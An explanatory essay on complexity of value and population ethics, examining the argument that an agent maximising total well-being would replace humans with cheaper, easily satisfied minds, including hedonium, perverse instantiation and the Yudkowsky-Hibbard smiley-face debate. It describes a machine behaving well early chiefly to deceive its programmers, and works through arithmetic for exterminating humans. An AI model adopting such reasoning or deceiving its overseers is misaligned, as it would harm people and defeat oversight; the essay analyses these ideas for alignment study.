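# Complexity of value and the argument that maximising satisfaction would replace humans with easily satisfied minds

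## Utility, well-being and the space of possible minds

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short specification, made without further study of humans, picks out what humans value. A companion argument in moral philosophy concerns what would happen if someone acted on a short specification anyway. Suppose an agent aims only to produce as much satisfaction as possible and can make any mind it likes. To be satisfied, humans need food, space, company and years of upbringing, and many stay discontented even so. Some other possible mind would presumably get more satisfaction out of the same materials. The agent would then do best by making minds of that kind, and it would have no reason to keep using the materials for humans.

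### Totals and averages

The aim of producing as much as possible comes from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Well-being means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. If N individuals ever exist, and w₁ is the lifetime well-being of the first, w₂ that of the second and so on, the value of an outcome is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = N × Q

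where Q is the average. The words "ever exist" matter. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, counts everyone in the whole history of the universe and not only those alive at some date.

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, regardless of population size. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, compares a world of 100 people at well-being level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both contain 1,000 units of well-being, so they are equally good on the total view, but the first is better on the average view.

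Both views are axiologies, theories of which outcomes are better rather than which acts are permitted. Greaves points out that even moral theories that strictly limit what people may do need an axiology, because any plausible theory of this kind must give some weight to how good the results are. A person could therefore agree that replacing humans would produce a world with more value and still hold that nobody may do it.

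The total view also needs a zero point, because each extra life changes the sum by its own level of well-being. At zero, an extra life makes no difference, and philosophers usually put this point where a life becomes worth living. The total view then entails what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however well off, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total of a trillion units. A trillion people at level 1 have the same total, so a trillion and one people at that level would be a better population on this view.

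The average view avoids this result but has other problems. Adding a few miserable people can lower the average less than adding many people with good but below-average lives, so the view sometimes favours adding the miserable ones. Greaves lists this as the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view also ranks one extremely happy individual above ten billion people who are very slightly less happy, so it does not protect humans from an agent that can make happier minds. It weakens the reason to make many such minds but does not remove it, since the average includes everyone who has ever lived and each new mind above it still raises it a little. The literature on replacement mostly uses totals, as does population ethics in general. Grill (2023), who defends a version of the average view, grants in *The Sum of Averages* that views which sum dominate the field.

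### What the sum is a sum of

The formula does not define well-being. Philosophers usually divide theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

A woman spends her evenings for three years writing a novel. Many of the evenings are miserable, but she finishes and the book is good. A hedonist holds that her well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so the bad evenings count against the project, her delight at the end counts for it, and the existence of a good novel adds nothing further. A desire theorist holds that she wanted to write a good novel and did, so her life went better in that respect, even if she never learned that it was good. An objective list theorist holds that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people in themselves, so the novel counts as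 an achievement whether or not she enjoyed it or much wanted it.

In Robert Nozick's experience machine, someone who wants to write a novel is put in a tank, where a machine gives her the experience of writing it. For a hedonist, nothing is missing. On a desire theory something is missing, because she wanted to write a novel, not to have the experience of writing one. On an objective list theory, the achievement is missing. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, and many people share that intuition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it does not settle the matter. A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure when they do not aim at it directly, so an attachment to real activities is useful for pleasure and proves nothing about what is good.

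One could also change what she wants instead of her surroundings. Suppose she loses interest in novels and acquires an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the lawn. John Rawls made the grass-counter famous; his was a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options. On a desire theory, counting grass may now be the best life for her. This variation matters more for the replacement argument than changing her surroundings, because a maker of minds chooses their desires as well as their circumstances, and a lawn takes fewer resources to provide than a literary career. An objective list theory blocks this shortcut, but it may not block others, since some non-human minds might also need fewer resources for achievement and friendship.

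A similar problem arises for hedonism. Suppose a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years of rich human life and life as a barely sentient oyster, with faint pleasures, for as long as it likes. If Jeremy Bentham was right to measure pleasures by duration and intensity, the soul should prefer the oyster's life if it is long enough. J.S. Mill argued that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of a lower pleasure equals a higher one, though critics have long asked whether this view is still hedonism. Total utilitarianism with Bentham's measure has the same implication across lives, since the faint pleasures of enough oysters would outweigh those of the rich human life.

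All such exchanges depend on the assumption that the same account of well-being applies to every creature that has well-being, a view philosophers call invariabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most common view, covering non-human animals and perhaps AI systems. Someone who thinks humans and other minds have different kinds of well-being would first have to explain how to add the two together.

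### Two senses of "utility"

Writers on this subject often use "utility" where this section has used "well-being", but "utility" has a second meaning that can invalidate the argument. In economics and decision theory, a utility function describes what an agent chooses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Their proof does not require the agent to feel anything.

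The zero and unit of a utility scale are also arbitrary. Suppose an agent ranks A below B and B below C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C. B's utility must then be halfway between the other two. Utilities of 0, 50 and 100 describe this agent, and so do 7, 8 and 9. Replacing any utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, changes none of the agent's choices. Total utilitarianism needs a fixed zero and a fixed unit that is the same for everyone. If one simply added the utilities of a human and a machine, multiplying the machine's by a million would let its preferences outweigh the human's, although neither would behave differently.

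Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that economists, and later philosophers, have made mistakes by confusing the two senses of "utility". He imagines that a day is good for someone in proportion to the hours she spends on deep philosophical problems. If her utility measured her good, one hour for certain would be as good for her as a coin toss between two hours and none. Quite plausibly the certain hour is better. In that case her utility function still describes her choices correctly, but it does not measure how well things go for her. Kenneth Arrow made the same point about the 1944 theorem in 1951. Others, including John Harsanyi, have defended the opposite view, and Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, mentions an argument by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that the two quantities do coincide once one allows for the limits of what people can perceive. That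 would be a substantive discovery about people rather than a consequence of what "utility" means.

Distinguishing these senses of "utility" prevents several bad inferences. Every coherent agent maximises utility, but it does not follow that a coherent agent ought to maximise the sum of well-being. As *The Difference Between Utility and Utility* puts it, "not all utility maximizers are utilitarians". Complexity of value also allows that a utility function could represent human values, but holds that the function would be long.

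An agent that prefers more paperclips to fewer gains utility with each paperclip, but this need not make anyone's life go better. Concluding that it does requires a desire theory of well-being and the judgement that this agent's desires count. It is unclear how simple an agent can be before its desires stop counting. Tomasik is willing to give a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees an extremely tiny weight, but he guesses that ten million thwarted thermostats matter less than one mouse shivering for half a minute. Most people would give the thermostats no weight. A desire theorist who counts very simple systems could satisfy preferences with far fewer resources than one who counts only conscious agents.

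### Minds unlike ours

How much satisfaction an agent could produce by choosing which minds exist depends on how many kinds of mind are possible. Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, the range of possible minds is wide even among intelligent ones, which need not come to care about roughly what thoughtful humans care about.

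Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is more modest than it sounds, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered the man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but notes that the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be excellent at getting what it wants but lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom also allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how hard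 they would be to build.

If goals and intelligence can vary independently, an agent free to make any intelligent mind has far more options than it would if intelligence determined goals, and human minds are a small part of that range. Bostrom illustrates how similar humans are with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill, who seem as different as two people can be but whose brains an observer might be unable to tell apart. Possible agents very unlike humans include ones whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks that minds like these would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

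The thesis supports only part of the replacement argument, because it is a claim about goals. Someone who identifies well-being with satisfied preferences gets nearly everything the argument needs from it, since some possible goals are very easy to fulfil. A hedonist also needs the premise that minds very unlike ours can feel intense pleasure with few resources. That depends on how consciousness arises from matter, about which there is no agreed theory. On either view, the thesis implies that the agent doing the replacing could understand perfectly well that humans hate what it is doing, without this giving it any reason to stop.

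One imagined being that recurs in the literature is the *wirehead*, which gets pleasure or reward directly, for instance through a wire into the brain's pleasure centre, without the activities that normally bring it. Tomasik observes that a wirehead might crave the stimulation without enjoying it, because wanting and liking seem to be different systems in the brain.

A *paperclip maximiser* is an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be more paperclips. According to the wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because, unlike a cure for cancer, they stir no feelings. A later version of the entry reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who introduced the example, has since said he meant a machine that people had given a quite different goal and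 that ended up with an arbitrary one. Many readers had taken the example as a warning against asking a machine for paperclips.

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI that fills the universe with hedonium and, for efficiency, leaves out every mental faculty not needed for pleasure.

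### What is good, and what one can write down

Some of those who expect an AI told to "maximize happiness" to make hedonium would welcome the result, as LessWrong notes, while others cite the prospect as evidence that what humans value does not reduce to happiness. Their disagreement is about what is good, but the wider discussion is ambiguous between that question and whether anyone could give a machine an instruction that reliably produces the good. Answering one question does not settle the other.

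A hedonist can state the good in a single sentence and still be unable to program it. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes whatever shortcuts its definition of pleasure permits. If that definition is slightly wrong, the AI fills the universe with something that feels nothing, which is worthless by the hedonist's own standard. Conversely, someone might think the good is too varied to summarise and still believe that a short instruction would be enough, as long as it told the machine to find out from people what they value.

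Yudkowsky's version of complexity of value, in *Complexity of value*, mainly concerns the question about instructions. He counts it as true if, using practical and acceptable methods of building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to specify a machine's preferences briefly so that running the machine achieves enough of the possible value. This claim goes further than orthogonality, because someone could accept that paperclip maximisers are possible and still think a good machine would be just as simple to specify. Yudkowsky denies that it would be.

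Yudkowsky's condition includes the phrase "enough of the possible value", so whether it holds depends partly on what is valuable. If hedonism were true and pleasure had a short physical definition that engineers could find, complexity of value would be false. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling what makes anything valuable at all. The replacement conclusion, that it would be right or better to replace humans with minds that yield more total well-being, depends much less on engineering. It could be true even if nobody ever managed to write the instruction, and a machine could carry out the replacement even if the conclusion were false.

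## The case that human values have no short description

Complexity of value implies that no short text can adequately tell a powerful machine what to aim for if the machine never studies humans to find out more. Yudkowsky argues for the thesis mostly with examples of what people care about and of simple aims that go wrong. He also gives a mathematical argument, but it proves less than it seems to.

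### What counts as short

"Short" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program that prints it is usually one that stores the whole record.

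An English phrase can be short without being simple in this sense. "Do what is good" is four words long, but people who hear it fill in the rest from what they already know about human life, and a program would have to contain that knowledge. LessWrong's *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* suggests that people overlook this because asking a machine for the good kind of happiness and not the weird kind seems much like teaching it to tell red objects from blue ones. The boundary between good and weird happiness is far more irregular, and a machine would need far more examples to learn it.

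The thesis concerns only specifications that describe the desired outcome directly. Yudkowsky allows that a machine might learn complicated distinctions from labelled examples, or build a model of humans to find out what they want. He calls such solutions "meta" because they add a level of indirection rather than hard-code one true goal.

He also excludes a very small program that might pick out human values by simulating entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. Strictly speaking, that program would be a short description of human values, but it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would destroy all those species along the way. So a proof that human values have low Kolmogorov complexity would not by itself refute the thesis, which is about descriptions that people could find and would be willing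 to use.

Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into smaller claims. Intrinsic complexity is the claim that what people value consists of many independent facts, which no simple rule generates. Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to one elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction happens to produce highly valuable outcomes in some other way. He adds that value is fragile, meaning that a specification with a small part missing or wrong can lose most of the value. If value were not fragile, a short approximation might be good enough.

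### Things people want for their own sake

The philosopher William Frankena, in his textbook *Ethics*, listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life and consciousness, health and strength, various pleasures, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, security, adventure and a good reputation.

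A long list can still have a short explanation. People eat, lock their doors and see doctors, and the desire to survive explains all three. Yudkowsky grants that many human choices share a simple explanation like this, but he thinks the items on Frankena's list do not reduce to survival or to one another.

Some attempts to reduce human values to happiness seem plausible only when we imagine an agent with little power. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, so a weak agent that cared only about happiness might well give people more freedom. Yudkowsky's test is to look for another way to produce more happiness than freedom does. An agent that could rebuild brains would find one, because it could set them to maximum happiness directly, and it would then have no use for freedom. It would have no use for friendship either, since it could give people the pleasure of company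 while they were alone.

The test shows that happiness and freedom are different goals, but not that freedom would still matter in a world of permanently happy brains. A hedonist can accept the result and conclude that freedom wouldn't matter there, but can no longer assure others that a machine maximising happiness would preserve freedom as a side effect.

Yudkowsky also imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs, each receiving high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human living in a perfect simulation. The person explains that beliefs should be true and relationships should be with real people. The AI then asks what a good relationship is. The earlier answers don't settle this, because each new question concerns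 something else the person happens to want.

He calls this "a very bad example" that may still convey the right intuition. He concludes that defining worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for recognising cats in pictures. Machines now recognise cats very well, but they learn to do so from examples, which the thesis allows. The dialogue's result also depends on the person's corrections. A hedonist would have accepted the wired brain, and perhaps the programs too, if the programs felt anything.

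*Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, explains why human wants would be so varied. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is the spread of an individual's genes through its own offspring or those of its relatives. No human had an explicit concept of this fitness before the twentieth century. People have no instinctive horror of condoms, and they enjoy sex even when it cannot lead to a child. Humans inherited many separate desires that had tended to spread their ancestors' genes, rather than one desire for fitness, and they want the objects of these desires for their own sake. The title likens the desires to fragments of a god's single purpose.

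If this is right, it is unsurprising that human motives follow no simple formula. Selection favoured reproductive fitness, which is simple to describe, but hardly anyone wants to maximise it. However, the essay is about where motives come from, and a further argument is needed to show that every motive belongs among a person's values.

One might still hope that a machine could learn all of morality from a modest number of good examples, because humans generalised in a similar way when acquiring knowledge. Natural selection favoured people who could find fruit, avoid poisonous snakes and work out who was plotting against them. Their descendants used the same kind of brain to discover general relativity. Yudkowsky attributes this to a simple core of factual reasoning, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. An agent with this core can answer questions quite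 unlike the ones that shaped it.

He thinks values have no such core, so an AI that learns to behave well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth. He would even distrust an AI that seemed to produce correct moral answers from no apparent source, since it might have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. This contrast clarifies the thesis but adds little evidence for it. Someone who thinks morality does have a core, such as equal concern for everyone's well-being, would find no reason here to change their mind.

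### Simple aims that go wrong

Another way to argue for the thesis is to imagine something powerful and literal-minded pursuing an aim that can be stated briefly, and ask whether anyone would want the result. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a genie that gives people fifty years to choose a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever.

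The result of maximising pleasure depends largely on how pleasure is defined. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine maximising human pleasure in this sense could add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel, or it could rebuild their brains so that they got the same pleasure from lying motionless on the ground. If the definition covers any reward signal, including those in digital minds, the machine could make trillions of tiny minds and maximise each one's signal.

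Other aims do no better. A machine told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. A machine told to satisfy human desires would probably find it easier to change the desires than to satisfy the existing ones. People have preferences that contradict each other and often conflict with other people's, so no world could satisfy them all. The machine could remove both kinds of conflict by making everyone want only to lie on the ground.

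Adding restrictions to a machine's goal may only lead it to another unintended solution. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases in which a machine meets the stated criteria of its goal but violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a constant grin. If the goal rules out direct interference with those muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom grants that the machine may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

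All these aims are invented, and they may be cruder than anything a researcher would propose. When Yudkowsky's editors asked him to quote real people, he chose Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for machines because he could imagine a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", and wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. Hibbard also warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines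 to value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quoted an early version of Yudkowsky's objection, that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do.

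Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that Hibbard was calling the machine stupid only because it did not do what its programmers wanted. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so there is no separate intelligence that reads the code and rejects it if the goal looks foolish. A machine could tell a smiley from a face and still have a goal that either would satisfy. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody has a reason to teach it that they are wrong. Once it can make them, its goal gives far more weight to a galaxy of smileys than to a few frowning programmers.

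In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates the point about teaching with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

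In the same way, a machine whose training examples include human smiles, frowns, cats and boats might learn "human smiles", or it might learn "human smiles and molecular smileys". Both rules fit every example it has seen, as do a vast number of others. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. Which rule the machine adopts depends on how it generalises. People who find it obvious that a smiley is not a smile are relying on what they want the machine to do, since they would say that the Mona Lisa was smiling if they were sorting paintings.

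The examples do not settle the matter, but this does not show that a real machine would choose the smileys, and Hibbard could still hope for one that generalises roughly as people do. Yudkowsky's further objection does not depend on bad generalisation. A machine that learned exactly what people call a human smile would behave well while pleasing people was the only way to get smiles, but later it could fix real faces in permanent smiles and make copies of them. One reader of the essay added that such a machine would give little weight to the few smiles it earned early, so its main reason for behaving well would be to deceive its programmers.

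Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004. The machine would keep updating its concept of happiness, and agreement from those it currently recognised as human would reinforce the updates. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce whatever its concepts classified as people agreeing.

The dispute ended when Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded a different error from the one Yudkowsky had alleged. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces, but admitted that his AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. Such an AI correctly recognises smiles and satisfaction, and produces satisfied humans in the easiest way. Better recognition would not have helped, because people care about more than whether they end up satisfied.

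In his short conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky argues that the problem has a solution, but not a simple one. He observes that people who first hear about the problem often propose a simple design that supposedly solves it. He argues that a wise strategy would have the machine learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

### Counting the short descriptions

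Even if many simple aims fail, the next one might succeed. Yudkowsky admits that he has no single demonstration that covers all of them, but he gives a reason to expect a simple aim to fail before examining it, based on a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity.

There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits. Shortening one of them by at least k bits means finding a program of at most n − k bits that prints it. Programs are themselves strings of bits, so the number of programs this short is at most

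1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

Each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ of the 2ⁿ strings can be shortened by k bits, and as a fraction of all the strings this is less than

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ = 2¹⁻ᵏ

For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits but only 15 programs of three bits or fewer, counting the empty one. So at most 15 of the strings, or fewer than one in 64, can be shortened by seven bits or more.

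Yudkowsky says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This bound is true but very loose. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the fraction is less than 2⁻⁷⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²³. One in 1,024 is roughly the fraction for a saving of ten bits.

The result is beyond dispute, but it applies to strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely, and human values did not arise that way. If a process tends to produce patterns, we can't infer much about its products from the rarity of patterns among all possible strings. The first million digits of pi look random, for example, but a short program can print them. A computer can usually compress 1,000 bytes of ordinary English prose to well below 990 bytes.

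The count also concerns exact reproduction, but a machine needs only a specification that achieves enough of the value, and many specifications might do that. Yudkowsky needs the claim that value is fragile, as well as the count, to rule out all the short ones.

A defender of the view that human values have no short description can argue that the burden of proof is on those who disagree. Human brains contain a great deal of information, and very few of the value systems they could implement are simple, so anyone who thinks that human values are among the simple ones should give a reason. That seems fair. But the evolutionary account of human values, rather than this counting argument, makes simple values look unlikely, and hedonists do give reasons for thinking that account is irrelevant.

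### What would survive reflection

Yudkowsky opens *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* by recounting a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing. Yudkowsky replied that he would never take them, even if they were far more fun than science. His refusal is good evidence that he wants to make discoveries as well as feel the joy of making them. A hedonist can accept this, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, and people can want things that do them no good. The case therefore raises the same dispute as Nozick's experience machine.

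Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on LessWrong, made an objection that does not assume hedonism. He asked why the complexity of human motives should carry over to the values a person would endorse after thinking for long enough. Some of it clearly should not, since a person with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing the cursing. Boredom is a harder case, because many people would dread a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over. Dai sometimes wished he were less easily bored, and he saw no reason to turn boredom from an emotion into a preference. In his view, a motive needs some reason in its favour before it counts as a value. People who start with a strong intuition that morality is simple might therefore end up with simple values without making a mistake.

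Other contributors asked whether he would give up sympathy for other people as well. Some motives seem likely to survive reflection because they affect how people reflect. Someone who loves their children, for example, will not readily choose to stop caring what happens to them. Another reply was that the supposedly simple theories are not very simple. A utilitarian has to decide what counts as a pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to use totals or averages, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Dai answered that this might make all values complex without making human values much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser.

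Dai's objection shows that *Thou Art Godshatter* cannot settle alone whether human values are complex, though it does not show that they are simple. It also suggests that the answer may differ from person to person. Someone wary of simplification could reflect for years and keep nearly everything on Frankena's list, while someone who distrusts evolved tastes might discard most of it.

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values as a reason to doubt or discard them. For example, if people prize reputation because it helped their ancestors reproduce, they would prize it whether or not it was worth having. But natural selection also explains why people like pleasure, so a hedonist who argues this way needs a separate reason to trust that preference.

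The dispute is partly about what value is. A commenter on Dai's essay *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* noted that complexity fits well with the view that value depends on human nature, which is complicated. Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, goes more naturally with simple values. The commenter cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism, though another reader found that the figures among specialists were 42.5% and 38.2%. But realism does not require simple values, and W.D. Ross, for example, was a realist who believed in several basic goods.

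Who is right may not matter much to someone building a machine. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article pointed out that even if all humans were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one definition of diamond. That uncertainty would be enough to rule out hard-coding the goal. Yudkowsky replied that complexity still matters for more modest machines. If it takes complicated values to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, then people who want only a limited tool have the same problem.

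In his essay, Dai accepts that human values are complex but questions what follows from this. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with *orgasmium*, another word for hedonium. As long as the alien cannot do this, it behaves much like a human. If it passed its values on to a superintelligent machine, the machine would create a very simple universe, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as a human's.

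Humans might be more like this alien than they think. Many human values do not seem to scale. A person can have about as much friendship or comfort as they want without using a whole galaxy. Suppose friendship and knowledge can each contribute at most 100 units of value, while pleasure contributes one unit for every star devoted to it. With 100 billion stars, a machine that pursued only pleasure would achieve 100 billion units out of a possible 100 billion and 200. Dai suggests that if only a few values scale, people could get almost everything they want from a machine with just those values, and might be able to write them in by hand.

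He does not claim to know which human values scale, and the suggestion assumes that values add up. If they multiply instead, a universe without friendship has no value, however much pleasure it contains. But if they add up, and pleasure is one of the few that scale, even someone with the full variety of human values would have to rank a universe of hedonium above almost any universe that left room for humans.

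## How maximising satisfaction favours minds that are easy to satisfy

Hedonium wins such a comparison because it would yield more pleasure per star than humans do. The same reasoning applies to any limited resource, and to satisfied preferences as well as pleasure. The LessWrong post *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* applies it to an AI programmed with conventional utilitarianism. The writer expects the AI to exterminate humanity and replace it with beings whose preferences are easier to satisfy, or who are easier to make happy, depending on which kind of utilitarianism the programmers had chosen.

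### The argument in steps

The argument has five premises.

1. One outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total, whoever has it.
2. The agent brings about the best outcome it can.
3. The agent can decide which minds exist, and has many designs to choose from.
4. Resources are limited, and every mind uses some.
5. At least one available design yields more well-being per unit of resource than humans do, by enough to cover the cost of the change.

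The agent therefore replaces humans. *Population Ethics* notes that utilitarians agree one should promote the sum of well-being if the number of people who will ever exist is fixed. The number is not fixed for an agent that can create minds, so the agent can raise the sum by changing who exists.

Suppose the agent has R units of resource. A mind of a certain design uses c units over its life and has lifetime well-being w. The agent can afford R/c such minds, so their total well-being is

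(R/c) × w = R × w/c

The agent has the same resources, R, whichever design it picks, so it picks the one with the highest w/c, the ratio of how well each mind's life goes to the resources that mind uses. Neither quantity determines the choice by itself.

For example, suppose R is 1,000,000 units of resources. If a human takes 1,000 units to support and has a well-being of 100, the agent can support 1,000 humans, whose total well-being is 100,000. If a simple mind takes 1 unit and has a well-being of 1, the agent can support a million of them, whose total well-being is 1,000,000. This is ten times the humans' total, although each simple mind has only a hundredth of a human's well-being.

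A mixed population does worse than one made up only of simple minds. If the agent spends a share x of its budget on humans and the rest on simple minds, the total is

R × [x × 0.1 + (1 − x) × 1]

This is highest when x is zero. The agent would keep some humans only if they were useful, for instance as caretakers of the other minds.

Replacing humans may also use up resources. If it uses K units, the simple minds get what is left, and the agent goes ahead as long as (1,000,000 − K) × 1 is more than 100,000. So it could use almost 900,000 of its million units to get rid of humans and still produce more satisfaction than by keeping them. The 100,000 already accounts for the well-being that humans lose by dying. Fear and pain along the way would lower the total further, but a painless method would avoid most of that.

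### What humans would need to break even

Writing h for humans and s for the simple minds, and ignoring the cost of the change, humans keep their place only if

w_h / w_s ≥ c_h / c_s

In the example, humans require 1,000 times the resources of simple minds but have only 100 times the well-being. Someone could reply that the real well-being ratio is much higher. One commenter on *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* thought this was the best answer to the whole problem. The commenter valued a human at about a million mice, and did not think a human required a million times the resources of a mouse.

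O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues the opposite about mice. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams. He compares their well-being using estimates of "welfare range", the gap between the best and the worst that an animal can feel at a given moment. The research organisation Rethink Priorities put this at slightly over half the human range for pigs and a third for chickens. It had not estimated mice, so O'Brien assumes a quarter. On these figures, a human has four times the welfare range of a mouse but eats 600 times as much, so mice turn food into well-being 150 times more efficiently.

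Length of life makes no difference to this ratio. A human who lives for 80 years has 40 times as long as a mouse to enjoy things, but also needs food for 40 times as long. Over a lifetime, a human therefore has 160 times the well-being of a mouse and eats 24,000 times as much. If the commenter's figure of a million to one also refers to whole lives, humans get about 40 times as much well-being as mice from the same amount of food. Humans also need houses and schools, so their advantage would be smaller if food were not the only resource counted.

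The two estimates of human well-being differ by a factor of more than 6,000, probably in large part because they count different things. O'Brien's calculation assumes that well-being is pleasure and measures its intensity. Someone who thinks that friendship and art contribute far more than simple pleasures will estimate human well-being as higher. O'Brien accepts that humans might then be the most efficient species, but the result would still be strange, because the maximiser would pave over the wilderness to make room for more people and let less efficient animals die out. The LessWrong post objects to the reply for a different reason, which is that if human satisfactions count for so much more, it is acceptable to do great harm to animals for small human gains.

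However, humans would have to produce satisfaction more efficiently than every other available kind of mind, not only mice. O'Brien chose mice because nobody reasonably doubts that they feel, but he expects some other species to be more efficient and says digital minds might be more efficient still. Digital humans would face the same problem, because animal brains are simpler and would probably be easier to copy digitally.

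Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give a more general reason to doubt that maximising well-being would favour humans. Minds could range in size from an insect's to one with more computing power than all of humanity. If a mind that uses ten times the resources has only five times the well-being, the agent should make vast numbers of tiny minds. If it has twenty times the well-being, the agent should make a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship between resources and well-being happened to change near the human level. Shulman and Bostrom find this somewhat unlikely, though it would be less surprising if the concept of well-being were tied to human nature.

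Even if human size were ideal, human structure might not be. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, but blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. An agent that wanted only awareness could leave out the visual processing.

A mind that produces satisfaction efficiently need not be simple. Nobody knows how well-being grows with the size of a mind, so the agent might favour tiny minds or giant ones, but it would replace humans in either case.

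### From mere addition to replacement

Derek Parfit showed with his mere addition paradox that a preference for large numbers of low-quality lives can also arise without assuming that we should maximise total satisfaction.

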